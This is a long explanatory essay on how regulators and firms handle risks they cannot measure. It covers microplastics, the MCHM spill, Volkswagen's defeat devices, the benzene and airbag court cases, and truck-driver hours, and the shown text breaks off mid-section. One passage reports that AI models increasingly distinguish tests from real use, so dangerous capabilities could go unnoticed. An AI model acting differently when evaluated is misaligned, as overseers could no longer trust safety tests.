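# Whether Unmeasurable Risks Should Reduce Regulatory Duties to Mitigate Them

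## Unmeasured risks and the rules for missing data

Many safety duties depend on a measurement. For example, a regulator must limit a pollutant once studies show that it harms people, or a manufacturer must add safeguards once tests show that its product is dangerous. An obligation to reduce a risk is a mitigation duty, whether a statute imposes it or a company adopts it voluntarily. The finding or number that brings the duty into force is its trigger. Sometimes nobody can tell whether a product has reached the trigger. A statute or policy may include a missing-data rule, which specifies what happens while that information is missing. Without a written rule, there is still a default, because the duty either applies in the meantime or it does not. This problem arises in pollution control, chemical safety and bank supervision, and more recently in the policies under which AI companies add safeguards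 as their models grow more capable.

Microplastics in American drinking water are a current example. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list, every five years, unregulated contaminants that public water systems must monitor. EPA's *Proposed Sixth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule* (2026), issued on 1 July 2026, lists 30 chemicals for sampling between 2028 and 2030. It omits microplastics, although the governors of seven states had petitioned for them. The governors used a provision that requires EPA to include any contaminant recommended by seven or more governors, unless it would displace others of higher public health concern, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *EPA Declines to Add Microplastics to Proposed UCMR 6* (2026). EPA gave a different reason for leaving microplastics out. It said that no validated method can measure them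 in drinking water with the accuracy, precision and quality control that a national survey needs, and that it did not think it could develop one by the statutory deadline of 27 December 2026.

That reason is a serious one, because existing methods vary widely in the sizes and types of plastic particle they detect, according to WaterWorld's *EPA proposes UCMR 6 monitoring rule, leaves microplastics off testing list*. Two laboratories could therefore report very different figures for the same water. EPA does not regard microplastics as harmless, either. In April 2026 it put them on a draft list of candidates for regulation, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised in EPA's announcement to "pursue answers". But Jenner & Block expect no limit on microplastics until the substances have gone through the monitoring programme. Monitoring requires a method, and a limit requires the national data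 that monitoring produces, so the lack of a method prevents a limit without anyone having to find that microplastics are safe.

### Why a risk goes unmeasured

A hazard is a thing or activity that could cause harm, and its risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity. People can know of a hazard for years without having a reliable estimate of its risk.

Risks often go unmeasured because nobody has studied them. On 9 January 2014, a storage tank in West Virginia leaked crude MCHM, a mixture used to clean coal, into the Elk River, a mile and a half upstream of the intake of a utility that supplied some 300,000 people. Manuel (2014), in *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, reports that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) searched for toxicity data and found only the manufacturer's safety data sheet. CDC staff took one figure from it, the dose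 that kills half of the test animals, and worked out overnight that people could drink water containing up to 1 part per million. Six days after the leak, when the water in many districts had been declared fit to drink, state officials advised pregnant women to keep drinking bottled water.

Nothing about MCHM made it hard to study. The manufacturer held proprietary studies that federal agencies obtained only after the spill, so a risk that seems unstudied may have been studied by a company that kept the results to itself. The National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal testing programme, then spent about a year on experiments with rodents, fish, worms and cells. NTP's *West Virginia Chemical Spill* reports that exposure at or below CDC's level is unlikely to be linked to any known health effect. This supported CDC's guess, but nobody in Charleston could have known that at the time of the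 spill.

People want to measure microplastics but lack an accepted method. California has adopted its own standardised method, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes, so "no method exists" here means that no method meets EPA's requirements for a national survey. A cruder method might still be good enough for some other decision, such as where to look first.

The thing being tested can also distort the results. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in about 590,000 diesel vehicles that detected an emissions test, turned on the full emissions controls during it, and reduced them in normal driving. Regulators' test results were therefore wrong, and on the road the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that AI models now more commonly distinguish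 between a test and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers installed deliberately, this ability can develop in an AI model without anyone intending it.

These gaps call for different remedies. Money and a year of laboratory work filled most of the gap on MCHM. If no test method exists, researchers have to develop one, and nobody can promise when they will finish. If the object distorts the test, repeating the test only adds false assurance, so somebody has to change the procedure. EPA did this when it announced screening for defeat devices a week after its first notice to Volkswagen. An order to test the product or keep it off the market is therefore a modest demand in some cases and close to a ban in others.

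### Risk and uncertainty

Discussions of unmeasured risk usually go back to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for measurable chances and called the rest "uncertainty". An insurer with records of many thousands of houses knows roughly how many will burn next year. The founder of a new kind of business has no similar cases to count, because the situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique".

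By that standard, many unmeasured risks are not uncertainties, because they could be measured. The toxicity of MCHM, for example, was measurable, but almost nothing about it was public. Knight's category of uncertainty fits better where there is no series of past cases, and *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) applies it to AI law for roughly that reason. Laws that sort AI systems by risk assume that someone can calculate the likelihood of harm, but a system's effects where it is actually used may be too uncertain for that.

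Knight also wrote that for a decision taken on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, which fits poorly with how people often use the distinction. The person turns an opinion into a rough probability and acts on it as on any other odds. But Knight added that few decisions are truly isolated, since a person makes many of similar size over a lifetime and the errors partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that stake one's whole fortune or life.

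Knight was writing about business and drew no lesson for regulators. On his account, though, the lack of a measurement is no reason to give a danger less weight. This is clearest for harms so large that nobody gets a second try, because there is nothing to average them against. Applying this to government is difficult because an official, unlike Knight's businessman, has to defend a rough estimate to other people, including the courts and the firms that will pay for the regulation.

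### The regulator's duty and the firm's duty

Missing data can delay a regulator's duty to act, which is a duty to make or enforce rules, or a firm's duty to mitigate, which is a duty to make its own product or plant safer. In the microplastics case, EPA has a duty to list contaminants, and water utilities have a duty to monitor whatever EPA lists. These duties produce data that might later support a duty to mitigate, but they would not themselves remove microplastics from the water. In the Elk River case, according to a spokeswoman for the state's environmental agency quoted by Manuel, the law did not allow the agency to regulate the tanks, so no finding about their contents could have triggered a duty to regulate them.

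Whether a duty falls on an agency or a firm affects who holds the missing information and who gains from its absence. An agency without data may lack money, staff, a method or the will to look, while a firm without data about its own product may have chosen not to pay for it. The effects of the burden of proof, meaning who must show what and who loses if nobody can show anything, also depend on who bears it. Placing the burden on an agency can leave a whole industry without a rule, whereas placing it on a firm can keep one product behind safeguards it does not need.

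### Four missing-data rules

Lawmakers can treat the unknown as safe, so that a duty has no force until somebody proves that its trigger has occurred. The proposed monitoring list works this way for microplastics. This rule spares firms and their customers from paying to address all suspected risks, many of which turn out not to exist. It also leaves the public exposed until somebody finds the proof, which may never happen if nobody has a reason to look for it.

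Regulators can instead treat an unmeasured risk as dangerous, so that the duty to mitigate applies until someone shows that the risk is below the threshold that triggers it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several AI developers did this voluntarily in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

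Rules can treat the unknown as dangerous to a greater or lesser degree, as the toxicologists' work on MCHM shows. Slides by TERA (2019), a toxicology organisation, set out the formula behind CDC's level. The formula takes a dose that had no observed effect on rats, 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and multiplies it by the weight of a 10-kilogram child. It then divides the result by the one litre of water the child drinks daily and by an uncertainty factor of 1,000, which gives 1 milligram per litre, or 1 ppm. The uncertainty factor is the product of three factors of 10, one for the step from animals to people, one for differences among people, and one for gaps in the data. The last is a standard safety margin for missing studies and isn't based on anything known about MCHM.

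An independent panel reviewed the same evidence a few months later. Dourson, Ezra and colleagues (2014), in *Report of Expert Panel Review of Screening Levels for Exposure to Chemicals*, kept the factor of 1,000 but allowed for the rats' five-day dosing week, for the larger amount of water that infants drink relative to their weight, and for exposure through skin and air. They recommended 120 parts per billion, about an eighth of CDC's level. They justified the last factor of ten by the lack of studies on development and reproduction and of a study in a second species. Without that factor, their level would have been about 1,200 parts per billion, slightly above CDC's.

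A third possibility is to use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the risk itself. The panel did not know at what stage of life people are most sensitive to MCHM, so it used water intake as a proxy and protected those who drink the most for their weight, formula-fed infants of one to three months. In AI policy the usual proxy is the amount of computing power used to train a model. A simpler option is a fixed minimum, a basic precaution required of everyone regardless of what is known about the risk. After the spill, for example, West Virginia passed a law that requires annual inspection of aboveground chemical tanks. Proxies and minimums are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but the quantity in the rule can stop tracking the actual danger.

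Finally, lawmakers can combine a provisional duty with a duty to gather the missing information. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* contains a version of this arrangement. Governments need sufficient scientific evidence to keep food-safety and plant-health restrictions in force, except as Article 5.7 provides. When the evidence is insufficient, that article, which Lang (2008) analyses as an exemption, permits but does not require a government to restrict a product provisionally, based on the pertinent information available. A government that does so must seek the information needed for a more objective assessment, rather than leaving that work to the exporter, and must review the measure within a reasonable time.

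EPA's plan for microplastics has half of this structure, since the agency promises research but imposes no interim duty. A regulator could also do the reverse and impose a provisional duty with no deadline for the research. That duty would become permanent without anyone having to justify it.

### What the rules do to the incentive to test

Rules for missing data also affect whether firms collect the data. Suppose safeguards for a product cost C = $10 million, a test costs t = $1 million, and the product is dangerous with probability p = 0.2. The test is accurate, the regulator sees the result, and a firm must install the safeguards if its product tests as dangerous. A firm that tests therefore expects to pay t + pC = $1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million.

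| Missing-data rule | Cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown counts as safe | 0 | 3 million |
| Unknown counts as dangerous | 10 million | 3 million |

If the unknown counts as safe, the firm will not run even a free test, because testing exposes it to an expected bill of 2 million that it can avoid by staying ignorant. If the unknown counts as dangerous, the firm tests whenever t + pC is less than C, which means whenever t is less than (1 − p)C, or 8 million here. A firm that is nearly sure its product is dangerous will skip the test and install the safeguards, which is also sensible.

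A fixed minimum of precautions still leaves the firm with an incentive not to test. Suppose every untested product requires basic precautions that cost 2 million, and a bad test result replaces them with full safeguards that cost 10 million. Without testing, the firm pays 2 million. If it tests, it pays 1 million for the test, then faces a 20% chance of needing the full safeguards and an 80% chance of needing only the basic precautions, for an expected total of 4.6 million (1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). A provisional duty with a deadline removes the choice by requiring the firm to test and to pay for interim precautions until the result comes in.

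Legal scholars noticed this pattern long ago, as in Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Polinsky and Shavell (2012) examine a related problem, in which a duty to disclose known risks reduces a firm's incentive to learn about them. The model is too simple in at least one respect, because real firms can test in private. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, describes companies that have postponed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the research that would inform it. The model also leaves out liability after the event, which can encourage either too much testing or too little. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that a seller who must compensate for unforeseeable harm has a reason to over-test in secret, so as to drop or fix a bad product before the public notices,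 but also a reason to under-test, in case a whistle-blower leaks the result.

### When no test exists

Incentives to test are irrelevant if no test is available. The regulator then has to decide about safeguards directly. Let H be the harm that the product would do if it is dangerous and has no safeguards, and assume that safeguards prevent all of it. The expected harm without safeguards is pH. Safeguards are worth their cost when pH exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds the break-even probability, C/H. If C is 10 million and H is 5 billion, the break-even probability is 0.2%.

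The method is attractive because nobody has to know p, only whether it is above or below 0.2%, which is often much easier to judge. In the testing example, the product's p is 20%, 100 times that threshold. If untested products count as safe, the maker saves an expected 3 million by not testing and leaves the public with an expected harm of 1 billion.

In *The Limits of Quantification*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) recommends this kind of reasoning to American agencies that cannot put a figure on a rule's benefits. They should ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. Sunstein (2013) observes in *Nonquantifiable* that the method is most useful when an agency can identify a lower or an upper bound. If experts can defend the claim that p is at least 1%, safeguards costing 10 million pass easily. If they can defend only a range from 0.01% to 5%, the break-even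 point falls inside the range, and the calculation cannot show whether the safeguards are justified.

The simple formula also overstates the case for safeguards, which may fail and may deprive the public of benefits, on top of the firm's costs, by delaying a useful product or making it worse. If B is the value of those lost benefits and e is the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent, the break-even probability becomes (C + B)/(eH). If the safeguards prevent half the harm and users lose benefits worth 40 million, the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 2%. Errors in the test, where there is one, would complicate the calculation further.

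H is usually the least certain number. People who cannot estimate the probability of a novel harm can seldom estimate its size with much confidence, and every tenfold increase in the assumed harm divides the break-even probability by ten. With H at 50 million, the same safeguards would pay for themselves only if the chance of danger were at least 20%. With H at 500 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.002%, which almost any suspicion could meet. Critics of precaution object to it partly for this reason.

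## Benzene: proof of significant risk before regulation

The strongest authority in American law for treating an unknown risk as safe is a Supreme Court decision about benzene, a solvent and ingredient of petrol that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on what American workers may breathe, had cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 without estimating how many workers would fall ill at 10 ppm. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. No opinion had a majority. In the leading one, known as the plurality opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens concluded that OSHA had to find a significant risk at the old limit before it could impose a new one.

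### How OSHA arrived at 1 ppm

OSHA had adopted the 10 ppm limit in 1971 from an existing consensus standard. By 1976 its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), considered it proven that benzene causes leukaemia, but the proof came from workers exposed to high levels. NIOSH then studied 748 workers at two Ohio factories and found seven leukaemia deaths, where it would have expected 1.4. Its interim report put their exposure at 0 to 15 ppm. That range was too low, because a 1948 survey of one of the factories had recorded levels well over 100 ppm, with peaks up to 1,000. OSHA conceded that it could not tie the deaths to any particular level of exposure.

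Only one study pointed to leukaemia at low doses. Researchers at Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and the three men had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. The researchers did not regard this as proof, because all three men had probably handled other suspected carcinogens and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures.

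OSHA did not think it needed better evidence, because its policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless somebody demonstrated one. It then set the limit as low as was feasible for industry. Some scientists supported the assumption, arguing that a single molecule of a carcinogen could damage DNA and start a tumour. Others replied that the body repairs much of this damage and that each person probably has a safe threshold. But nobody could calculate those thresholds, and even industry's witnesses agreed that only a limit of zero would protect every worker with certainty. Companies could therefore never have met OSHA's burden of proof.

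The 1 ppm figure did not come from evidence about leukaemia either. NIOSH had first chosen it for another chemical, vinyl chloride, because it was about the lowest level simple instruments could detect. For benzene, NIOSH also worried that a lower limit might force employers to remove the traces normally present in outdoor air. OSHA then checked that industry could afford the limit, estimating $266 million in capital costs, $187 million to $205 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million in each later year.

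An industry witness estimated that OSHA's benzene standard would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years, though he called the data behind the estimate "lousy". OSHA rejected the estimate and said only that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

### What the plurality required

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a new limit would reduce it. It also had the burden of proving that a significant risk was at least more likely than not.

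Stevens gave two illustrations of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion risk of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The two risks are closer than they look, because the first is for a single drink and the second is for regular exposure. Someone who drank five glasses of that water a day for 70 years would face a risk of about 1 in 8,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure nevertheless became a reference point for OSHA.

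Stevens wrote that the significant-risk requirement was no "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. It could make conservative assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them, and so err toward protecting workers too much rather than too little. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and use the results to tighten the limit later. The plurality thus left room for a duty to gather information without proof of significant risk, but did not decide how far that duty could go.

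The best argument for the requirement is that an agency facing many hazardous chemicals cannot put the worst first without at least a rough idea of how large each risk is. NIOSH had published a list of 2,415 potential occupational carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively concluded that 269 of them were proven. OSHA's policy would have set the lowest feasible limit for each proven carcinogen, however few workers it threatened and however many experts thought the danger trivial. Cost would have mattered only when an industry could no longer bear it. The benzene rule would have reduced the exposure of about 35,000 workers, and in the part of the refining industry that produces benzene, it would have cost about $82,000 for each of 300 workers. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of Stevens's opinion, added that a company that spends heavily on one speculative risk has less left for others that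 may be worse.

OSHA was already making such judgements without explaining them. It excused employers from monitoring and medical examinations where benzene was below 0.5 ppm, although its own policy implied that some workers would be at risk at those levels. It also excluded more than 795,000 petrol station employees from the rule. A requirement to say which risks are significant would at least have made those choices explicit.

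The plurality's test handles doubt poorly. Suppose experts see a 30% chance that working at 10 ppm kills 100 workers in every 1,000, and a 70% chance that it kills none. The expected toll is 30 per 1,000, thirty times Stevens's example, yet OSHA could not say that 10 ppm is more likely than not to be dangerous. If they instead see a 60% chance of one death per 1,000 and a 40% chance of none, the expected toll is only 0.6 per 1,000, but OSHA could act. A break-even calculation would rank these cases in the opposite order. OSHA could avoid the problem by counting the experts' doubt as part of the risk, so that each worker's 3% overall chance of death is significant, but Stevens did not discuss that reading.

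### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the plurality had invented its requirement and let a general definition override a more specific section of the Act. That section tells OSHA to use the "best available evidence" and, as far as is feasible, to choose the limit for a toxic material that best protects every worker from serious damage to health. Marshall thought Congress chose those words because it knew the evidence on many workplace chemicals would be incomplete.

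Marshall also explained why waiting would not soon produce the missing numbers. Leukaemia can appear anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and the delay is longer at lower doses. Employers had kept few records of past exposure, and the 10 ppm limit was recent. Direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would therefore be unavailable for the foreseeable future, and workers would meanwhile bear the burden of the uncertainty. If the Court insisted on a number, OSHA would either do nothing or "deceive the public" with figures based on arbitrary assumptions.

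Stevens replied that Marshall had misread the record. OSHA had declined to rely on risk estimates, rather than tried and failed to make them, at least partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable. On this account, the risk of benzene had not been measured but was perhaps measurable, and the case did not settle what an agency may do when a risk truly cannot be measured.

Powell did address that question, writing that nothing in the Act prevents OSHA from regulating when no known method can produce a reasonable estimate of the risk, and that OSHA could then rely on the weight of expert opinion. He voted against the benzene limit because OSHA had not supported its findings or explained why the benefits justified the costs. Marshall counted at least five justices, Powell and the dissenters, who accepted that OSHA may regulate a risk it cannot quantify. The decision therefore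 supports inaction less strongly than its outcome suggests.

Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against OSHA. He thought the Act did not settle how to regulate substances without a known safe level. He argued that Congress had to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths that were only statistically possible, and that it had unconstitutionally passed that choice to the Secretary of Labor.

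### Lead in petrol

Four years earlier, a lower court had let another agency act on evidence that was also incomplete. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead additive manufacturers sued, and a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington at first agreed with them. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required EPA to show with facts that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the human body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

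The full court reheard the case and upheld EPA's rules in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The vote was close, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted. Judge Skelly Wright began the *Ethyl* opinion by observing that agencies like EPA must sometimes act on "little or no evidence at all". The majority relied on the plain meaning of "will endanger", on EPA's reading of the phrase, and on Congress's decision to remove a requirement for factual findings from the bill. Endangering people means threatening them with harm, so EPA could act on suggestive evidence before anyone had proved an injury.

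The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. The Clean Air Act referred to danger, which can exist while the harm is still uncertain, so uncertainty did not prevent regulation. Stevens took the word "safe" in the workplace statute to imply that OSHA must first find a workplace unsafe. Congress had also dropped a findings requirement from the fuel provision, whereas it had softened the workplace bill after a senator complained that it aimed at "a utopia free from any hazards". EPA also faced a more lenient standard of review. The court asked whether its decision was arbitrary and capricious, which tests whether an agency has given a reasoned explanation, while OSHA had to support its limits with "substantial evidence".

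Yet the workplace statute also includes a promise that "no employee will suffer" material harm, which is at least as protective as the word "endanger". Four justices thought that this language settled the case. The plurality favored the other passage partly because it was worried about thousands of chemicals, a concern that a rule about one fuel additive did not raise. The decisions also differ less than their outcomes suggest. EPA still had to determine that lead endangered health, although the court let it draw that conclusion from imperfect evidence. OSHA had tried to replace the equivalent conclusion with a presumption.

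### The 1987 limit and the cost of delay

After the decision, researchers produced many estimates of the risk that OSHA had said nobody could calculate. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) estimated each worker's past exposure from old air samples, interpolating where there were gaps, and found leukaemia deaths at 3.4 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4). OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) then restored the 1 ppm limit, effective 10 December 1987.

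*More Lessons from Early Warnings* (The Synergist, 2016) reports that OSHA's analysis this time predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, and that only feasibility kept the agency from setting a lower limit. That rate is ten times the plurality's example of a significant risk. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, the old limit would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000. Stevens was right that OSHA could produce a usable estimate, but the estimate also suggests that workers had faced a very large risk while they waited for it.

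Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated the deaths caused by the delay. They combined figures on 238,000 exposed workers in seven occupational categories with the relationship between dose and leukaemia found in three epidemiological studies. About 9,600 of these workers had been exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm. Assuming that shorter or lighter exposure causes proportionately fewer deaths, they concluded that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

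Nine years under the 1978 rule would have cost industry about $730 million, based on OSHA's cost figures.

| Estimate of deaths over nine years | Deaths | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Industry witness, 1977 | 3 | $240 million |
| Nicholson and Landrigan, low | 30 | $24 million |
| Nicholson and Landrigan, high | 490 | $1.5 million |

The table is rough and probably overstates what the delay saved, since companies still had to meet the same limit after 1987. But it shows how much the case for the rule depended on a number that OSHA did not have. The 1978 rule looks like a bargain at the top of the range and very expensive on the industry's estimate.

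The count of deaths also needs some qualification because it includes workers who breathed more than 10 ppm, which was already over the old limit. The Supreme Court caused only part of the delay, because its 1980 decision left OSHA free to make the missing finding, and OSHA took seven more years to issue a new rule.

The assumption that risk is proportional to dose was also disputed. Brett, Rodricks and Chinchilli (1989), in *Review and update of leukemia risk potentially associated with occupational exposure*, found that assessments made since 1980 differed mainly in their estimates of past exposure and their mathematical models. *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk* (1989) argues that workers at the factory that supplied most of the exposure data may have breathed much more benzene than the published figures suggest. If so, the same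 deaths would imply less danger at low doses, and there might even be a safe threshold. As Marshall had predicted, the new numbers still depended on assumptions that the data could not settle.

### Limits for 428 substances

OSHA can meet the significant-risk requirement for one well-studied chemical, but meeting it for hundreds is much harder. From its creation to 1988, the agency issued only 24 standards for specific substances. Regulating 428 substances at that pace would have taken about 300 years, so in 1989 OSHA covered them all in a single rule. It tightened the limits for 212 substances, set first limits for 164 and left the limits for 52 unchanged. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

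Industry groups sued, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which considered the limits too weak. In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the entire rule. Judge Peter Fay wrote that OSHA could deal with many substances at once, but had to quantify or explain the risk of each one "at least to some reasonable degree". For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and declared the risk significant. Its limit for bismuth telluride, for example, appeared to rest on one study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration.

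OSHA answered that it had added safety factors to allow for small studies and for differences among people. But unlike the panel that later reviewed the drinking-water level for MCHM, OSHA had not explained how it chose its factors. Fay also doubted that the Act allowed safety factors that pushed a limit below the level the evidence supported. Some limits failed because they were too lax. OSHA expected 40 excess deaths per 1,000 workers at its new limit for vinyl bromide, and said it lacked time for further analysis.

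The total of 683 deaths for the whole package could not resolve the court's objection, because a few substances might have accounted for nearly all of them while companies paid to control the rest. But by striking down the whole package, the court also removed limits for carcinogens whose risks OSHA had modelled individually. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) revoked the new limits and restored the earlier ones, which mostly dated from 1971. The 164 newly covered substances lost their limits. Fay accepted that a combined rule might have been the only practical way to update the old limits, but said that OSHA would need Congress to change the Act first.

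### The requirement since then

Marshall was confident that later courts would abandon the plurality's approach, but they did not. In the cotton dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court addressed the question of costs that the benzene case had left open. It ruled that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits, so once the agency finds a significant risk, it can require any feasible protection. Fay noted that appeals courts have generally read that decision as giving the significant-risk requirement the majority it lacked in 1980. OSHA came to treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 as one it must regulate.

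The requirement to prove significant risk comes from the workplace statute and does not bind agencies acting under other laws. Some of those laws make companies prove that their products are safe, as Stevens acknowledged in the case of pesticides. Courts have applied the demand for an explanation more widely. In *Florida v. Becerra*, the state's 2021 challenge to federal health restrictions on cruise ships, the court quoted the 11th Circuit's 1992 decision, which found "mere conclusory statements" inadequate.

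## Airbags and truck drivers: agencies that did not gather data

The benzene decision restrained an agency that wanted to regulate before it had shown a significant risk. Agencies also cite missing data as a reason to withdraw a safety rule or not to write one, and American courts ask them to explain that choice. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), in which the Supreme Court examined the government's reasons for cancelling a rule on airbags and automatic seatbelts.

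### Why the government withdrew the airbag rule

The Department of Transportation had required seatbelts in all new cars since 1967, but too few people wore them. It therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. These were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay fastened to the door. In 1977 the department's car-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. The department ordered manufacturers to install one system or the other, starting with large cars in model year 1982.

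NHTSA had expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars. Most of those belts would be easy to detach, and anyone who detached one would have to make an effort to reconnect it, which people were already not doing with ordinary belts. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points. It cancelled the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion.

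Nobody doubted that crashes were dangerous or that seatbelts saved lives. The uncertainty was about the safeguard rather than the hazard, because nobody knew how many more people would wear seatbelts under the rule. According to the appeals court that first heard the case, belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points for the rule to justify its cost.

Even when an agency cannot reliably predict a rise in belt use, the expected rise may be large. Suppose automatic belts had a 50% chance of changing nothing and a 50% chance of raising use by 30 percentage points. NHTSA could not have reliably predicted even a 5-point rise, but the expected rise would have been 15 points, enough to justify the cost if benefits grow in proportion to belt use.

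### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

Federal courts can set aside an agency's rule if it is arbitrary or capricious. Judges check whether the agency examined the relevant data, considered the important aspects of the problem, and showed a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". They may not substitute their own policy for the agency's. They consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not explanations its lawyers think of later. An agency that fails the test can often reach the same result if it finds better reasons.

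If detachable belts did not work, NHTSA could have required airbags or automatic belts that people could not detach. All nine justices agreed that it had not adequately explained why it required neither. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, said that the industry's choice of an ineffective belt was no reason to drop the whole standard. NHTSA could have suspended the rule while it studied an airbag requirement, but it had to consider that option before cancelling the rule.

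Only five justices rejected NHTSA's reasoning about the detachable belts. They accepted that an agency may withdraw a standard, or decline to issue one, because of serious uncertainty, and that it does not need direct evidence for its conclusion. But White wrote that it is not enough to "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". The agency must explain what the available evidence shows and, usually, why it is acting before looking for more. The appeals court had gone further and said that only "a well justified refusal to seek more evidence" could save NHTSA's decision.

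Some evidence suggested that automatic belts increased belt use. In Volkswagen Rabbits, use averaged 34% with manual belts and 84% with automatic ones. NHTSA discounted this because the automatic belts came with an interlock that kept the car from starting until the belt was connected, and Congress had barred the agency from requiring interlocks. But General Motors sold its 1980 Chevettes without an interlock, and belt use in those cars was 31% with manual belts and 70% with automatic ones. A better objection is that buyers had chosen the automatic belts, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people would use automatic belts they had not chosen.

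White was willing to accept NHTSA's view of those trials, but he thought the agency had overlooked inertia. Motorists have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt that someone has reconnected keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and automatic belts might have turned many of them into regular users.

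Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four justices, found NHTSA's explanation adequate, though "by no means a model". The agency had said belt use would probably rise a little, but not enough to be worth the cost. Rehnquist also thought the change of policy seemed related to the election of a president from a different party, and that a new administration could legitimately give more weight to uncertainty and public resistance than the last one had. This is a good argument for leaving such decisions to agencies, since no amount of data can settle how much uncertainty people should accept before spending $1 billion, but it is a weaker argument for letting an agency ignore evidence it already has.

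The manufacturers had argued that withdrawing a rule should get the same light review as refusing to write one. The Court disagreed, because an existing rule reflects an earlier judgement about how best to carry out the statute, and an agency needs a reason to abandon that judgement. The same gap in the data can therefore have different legal effects depending on whether a rule is already in place. Courts defer more when an agency declines to make a rule, though the Supreme Court rejected such a refusal in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, its 2007 greenhouse-gas case. In a later brief, the Justice Department cited *State Farm* itself to argue that uncertainty is enough to justify declining to put a safety standard into effect.

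The decision did not order anyone to install airbags. But in 1984 the government issued a new version of the standard, which eventually required passive restraints in the front seats of all new cars, with some exceptions, according to another Justice Department brief.

### The eleventh hour of driving

Twenty years later, a federal appeals court discussed missing data at greater length in a case about tired truck drivers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which Congress created in 1999, limits how long truckers may drive. It proposed new limits in 2000 and adopted a rather different set in 2003. These were the main provisions for long-haul drivers:

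| | Old rules | 2000 proposal | 2003 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum driving per shift | 10 hours | 12 hours, including all other work | 11 hours |
| No driving after | 15 hours on duty, excluding breaks | 14 hours, including 2 hours of breaks | 14 hours, including breaks |
| Minimum time off between shifts | 8 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Record of hours | Paper logbook | Electronic recorder | Paper logbook |

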